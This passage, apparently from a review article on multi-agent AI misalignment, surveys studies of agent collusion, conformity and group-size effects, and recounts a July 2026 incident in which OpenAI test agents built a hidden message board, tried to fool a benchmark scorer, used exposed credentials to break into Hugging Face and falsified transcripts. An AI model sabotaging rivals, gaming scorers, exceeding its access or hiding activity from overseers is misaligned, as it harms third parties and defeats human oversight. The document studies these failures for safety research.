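Agents can also collude to get around rules. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) is summarised in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) as finding that repeated interaction can lead agents to violate protocols even when nobody explicitly tells them to misbehave. Choudhury and colleagues themselves found that agents with separate tasks often bypassed an unavailable reviewer by making changes for one another. If such violations develop only over many exchanges, a short test could miss them even if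 it includes several agents.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model had to translate one Python program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, so each found that something kept undoing its work.

All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. An agent translating the program alone would have had no other agents to sabotage.

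How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. It counted an episode as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution, as force if one locked the others out, and as passivity if all but one gave up. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out.

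Mythos 5 did not always behave well, despite the 98%. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

A truce can also leave a user without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the version that performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other agents abandoned their users' instructions. In many of the other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which left the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

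### Conformity and tipping points

Agents may also fail by agreeing too readily. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17 to 36% for the other models. Four voters choosing at random would produce a correct majority 31% of the time. When groups failed, either agents had not shared what only they knew, or the others had given it too little weight.

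In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a majority on an agent's opinion. They simulated groups of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent read a list of the other agents' opinions and then named the one it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, and the list omitted its own previous answer.

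Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion almost always fitted the formula

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own bias, with positive values favouring the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another and with an outside field.

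A large group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, this equation has two stable solutions, and the group can remain at the one its members are biased against. The bias is weak enough if

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h is 0.1, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. In theory, a group that starts with more than about 40% support for that opinion will end with about 99% support, while a group that starts lower will end with 3 or 4%. If h is 0.5, the agent chooses the first opinion 88% of the time in an even split, and the group will return to that opinion from any starting point.

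A temporary intervention can therefore have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues extended the equation to include stubborn agents that never change their opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 15 stubborn opponents would be enough to turn a group of 50 against the first opinion, and the group would keep its new opinion after they left. Only about six stubborn supporters would be needed to turn it back, because the bias also favours the first opinion.

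In the simulations, some groups changed their opinion permanently, while others returned to their original preference. Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run ended with that opinion. Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removing them also changed the group's opinion permanently. But groups of the same model always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, and even 225 stubborn opponents had no lasting effect in a similar test. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B always returned to their original preference on the gender question.

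Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where a group can get stuck for over 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. The Gemini and ChatGPT figures come from small versions of those models with little or no reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues also found that larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly. The wording of the instructions changed β and h somewhat, so a pair could fall inside the range with one wording and outside it with another.

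"Misaligned" in this study means only that the group holds an opinion it would not have reached from an even start. Many of the pairs are contested political questions, and a few are trivial, such as cats or dogs. The agents had only the list to base their choices on and faced no penalty for following the majority. The experiment does not show that they would help with a harmful task because others were doing so.

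### The effect of group size

De Marzo's agents could see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met only in pairs. In each meeting, both agents chose one of two words. Each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five meetings. They got no reward for agreement across the group, but in most cases the group eventually settled on one word.

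Larger groups were more likely to settle on one particular word. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. In other cases, the group reversed an individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of 6 or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with 5 agents would not have shown the reversal.

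The direction also varied by model. All four models began with nearly the same slight preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Large Llama groups often failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, which they say does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. All the agents in a group also ran the same model. The study is therefore better evidence that a group's size can change its behaviour than that larger groups are more dangerous.

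### Safety instructions in different languages

If groups can reverse individual preferences, they might also reverse the effect of safety instructions. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports such a reversal. The study varied how many agents in simulated groups of ten were instructed to behave in an aligned way, and scored each group on a composite index of "collective pathology". Increasing the number of instructed agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

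The improvement in English is much better supported than the harm in Japanese. The improvement appeared in all three model families tested, whereas the Japanese reversal was limited to particular models and only moderately significant (p = 0.038). In a larger experiment covering 16 languages, the instructions either worsened the index or had no effect in eight of them. That count combines harm with the much less worrying result of no effect, so it does not show how often such instructions backfire.

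A composite index also depends on which behaviours it includes and how it weights them. Even if the reversal is robust, it might not be a group effect, because the same instructions could make a single agent behave worse in Japanese. This single-author preprint is a good reason to test safety instructions in more than one language, but weak evidence that such instructions generally harm groups of agents.

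### Should tests examine the agent or the group?

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment depends on how agents interact and cannot be settled once for each agent. In its main example, agents acting for an aid organisation, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical supplies after an earthquake. All four parties want the supplies to arrive, but the aid organisation wants them to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Each agent could serve its user faithfully while the group distributed the supplies unfairly.

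Carichon and colleagues rely mainly on social science and present no experiment of their own. Anthropic's translation experiment provides some evidence for their view, because each agent understood its instructions correctly but the agents' instructions conflicted. Others make stronger claims. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, write that some group failures "cannot be reduced to individual agents". According to a press release from City St George's, the London university where Flint works, a model that is aligned alone can produce outcomes nobody chose when it runs beside copies of itself, and testing one agent will never reveal this.

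A sceptic can reply that many of these failures are dispositions of individual agents that ordinary solo tests did not bring out. The study behind the press release supports this reply. For their large groups, Flint and colleagues asked each model how likely it was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five meetings (1,365 cases), then simulated the agents from those answers instead of running a model for each one. The simulations agreed closely with smaller experiments that ran the models directly, so questioning a model alone gave the researchers everything they needed to know about it.

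The same is true of the work on conformity. An agent that reads a list of opinions cannot tell whether the other agents exist, and De Marzo and colleagues point out that a made-up list could lead a single agent to take positions it would otherwise reject. The values of β and h that they measured from individual answers correctly predicted which groups would stay stuck.

In one such test by Anthropic, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Asking the models about trust would not have been a sufficient test, because Anthropic says they all understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives but did not act on this without prompting.

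The sceptic is right in the sense that a single copy of a model, given exactly the same context, would behave the same way equally often, because if the weights are fixed, the next action depends only on context and chance. But a tester would first need that context, and in an open-ended conflict the other agents create it as they go. The practical question is whether a tester can predict what a group will do without running it.

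The translation experiment could help answer this if a tester replaced two of the three agents with simple scripts that only restore their own version of the program at intervals. If Opus 4.6 locked out the scripts as often as it locks out live rivals, it would be disposed to use force against obstacles, and a better solo test could have found this. If it often used force against live agents but rarely against the scripts, the escalation would depend on how the agents respond to one another. A sceptic could then write more aggressive scripts, so the comparison is fair only if the tester writes the scripts and records a prediction before seeing any group.

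The studies of conformity and group size suggest that such predictions can succeed when agents choose between two options. Making them still requires calculating or simulating how the group behaves, because nobody could tell from a list of 1,365 probabilities that Llama's preference reverses at six agents. No comparable prediction seems to exist for open-ended work such as the translation task.

Some failures would remain even if testers could predict every agent's behaviour, because the individual agents may not be at fault. For example, a solo test can measure how often an agent requests a place from a shared system, but whether that is too often depends on how many other agents are making requests.

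## What did the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show?

The largest documented case of reward hacking among interacting agents happened by accident in July 2026. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep apart from one another, jointly broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside analysis, came out the same day as the technical report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI.

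### How the attack developed

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task asks an agent to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The instructions ruled out any other approach. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from inside the program. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability, so many agents were mistakenly given an impossible task.

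Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they could all fetch software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a note asking others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to send over 70,000 messages and files.

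The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI was not checking how agents obtained them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer.

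Some of the agents looked for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one found working login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers the next day, and about 700 took part in the attack. Early on 12 July, many runs stopped abruptly, including those of the main coordinators, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had run code on 41 of the production machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

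The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so it is unclear how many, if any, raised their scores by cheating. Strictly speaking, much of this was attempted reward hacking.

### What the agents did together

Agents with impossible tasks could gain little from help with those tasks, but a general way to fool the scorer would help them all. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution to their task or records of other attempts. An agent could have several tags, and nobody checked the tags in detail.

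OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters because a stolen solution mainly helps agents working on that task, while knowledge of the scorer helps all of them. The classifier labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, but many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, which favours the scorer as the main motive.

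The agents also divided the work. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the newcomer. Agents also developed ways to reserve shared resources and veto one another's plans, although these did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

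Some agents risked failing their own task to inform the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so an agent working alone could never learn what the scorer did next. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. They could not use what the others learned, and a mistake could lose them their own score. "Recruiters" looked for agents willing to do this and sometimes pressured them. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

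That agent had already seen its flag, and the agents believed this would disqualify it. Volunteers in its position thought they had little to lose, so their volunteering is weaker evidence of altruism than it first appears. But other agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, even though each agent was working towards its own score.

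The information from finished runs is the clearest example of a result no agent could have reached alone. About half a dozen agents helped one volunteer agent prepare, and the volunteer sent back a fragment of information about how the scorer ran. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have managed several of the group's other achievements. They did not test this, and they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

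The board also spread the mistaken belief that the scorer checked transcripts. Any agent that read the ExploitGym paper might have expected such a check, but newcomers to the board heard about it from other agents as an established fact. An agent that had worked out its flag alone might simply have submitted it.

### Agents that held back

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

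Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised another agent's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away entirely. A second agent obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose to do neither because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to.

In another case, an agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The second agent's name suggests it was the one that had found the exposed credentials. Agents could therefore spread restraint through the board as well as hacks, but this veto stopped only one tactic, and the attack continued.

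No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found at most six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the board instead. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained had also become less likely to report harm, but they rarely took part in it.

### What caused it?

One agent justified continuing with the attack by reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning mentions two possible causes: a trigger that many agents shared, the impossible task, and the example of other agents. The model's training and the open channel between the sandboxes are two other possible causes.

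The evidence for a shared trigger is strong. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with the same problem also had the same ideas independently. For example, some had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one. Anthropic's copies also converged when they chose branch names.

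Having an impossible task did not always lead an agent to use the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 agents had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 used the board. Impossible tasks also do not explain the timing of the attack. The share of agents on the board that were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, within hours of one agent finding a way into Hugging Face's servers and another posting a working version. The agents' tasks had not changed that morning.

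The timing suggests that agents copied one another, as they did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Vaid. But those experimenters chose which agents saw a hack, whereas most agents on this board had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. The 90% rate among them is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond. Some may also have been following orders, since the classifier tagged 25 of the 100 agents as joining because of an assignment or a division of labour.

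A strategy could outlast the agents that devised it. Later, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

Training may explain why the agents were so ready to cooperate. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on, and that some of this behaviour had earned reward. Agents had been leaving each other messages through the shared service since May, while this model was being trained. By the time the July test began, the model had probably learned to look for such channels.

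Some of the disposition did not depend on a group of agents. On 13 May, an agent in training was missing a file and used another user's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for it, apparently without help from other agents.

The main set of transcripts allows a rough comparison of the two models. It contained 1,074 agents on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which had used the board. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, then about 62% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A difference in disposition could explain that gap. But the rates are uncertain, because Greenblatt (2026), a post summarising the findings, gives the 5% as a share of activity, not of agents. The two groups may also have differed in budget or arrival time. OpenAI found that agents with higher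 reasoning effort were more likely to use the board, perhaps because they were more persistent or because they had longer to find it.

Finally, the agents needed a channel to pool their work, and they partly created it themselves. OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July after agents had overloaded it, and the rebuilt version contained none of their old messages. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages there again through a different feature. Closing one route was not enough while the sandboxes still shared a service and the model was inclined to use it.

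All four causes were present at once, and there was no comparison group in which only one was missing. Separating their effects would require running the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a shared channel, and with a board that didn't mention the attack. It would also require testing a second model under the same conditions. If the attack needed all four causes, such an experiment could show that, but not how much each one contributed.

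After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. The agents' instructions probably mattered a great deal, but these tests did not measure the effect of letting agents communicate.

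OpenAI's records might allow a weaker comparison between agents that found the board and agents with the same model and task that did not. Those that found it had probably searched harder or longer, so they may have been more likely to attack even without it. Wijk and colleagues could not make even this comparison, because OpenAI had selected their transcripts by searching for agents that used the board or showed signs of the intrusion. They also could not query the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

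### How far to trust the investigations

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and excluded how the behaviour arose in training from the investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for what is known about training. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 was much more complete. The investigators could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages.

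Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that took some time to notice. For example, one agent did not make clear that an attacker had described its code deceptively. The investigators worry that such summaries made the attackers look too well-meaning or too well organised, and they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them deliberately. The attackers had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

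OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published analysis and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

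OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and calls this a rare and unexpected combination. It looks less surprising given OpenAI's own timeline, which shows that agents had been improvising message boards for two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board, and advised that the test could continue.

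OpenAI now has software that monitors its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company made that estimate after it knew what to look for.
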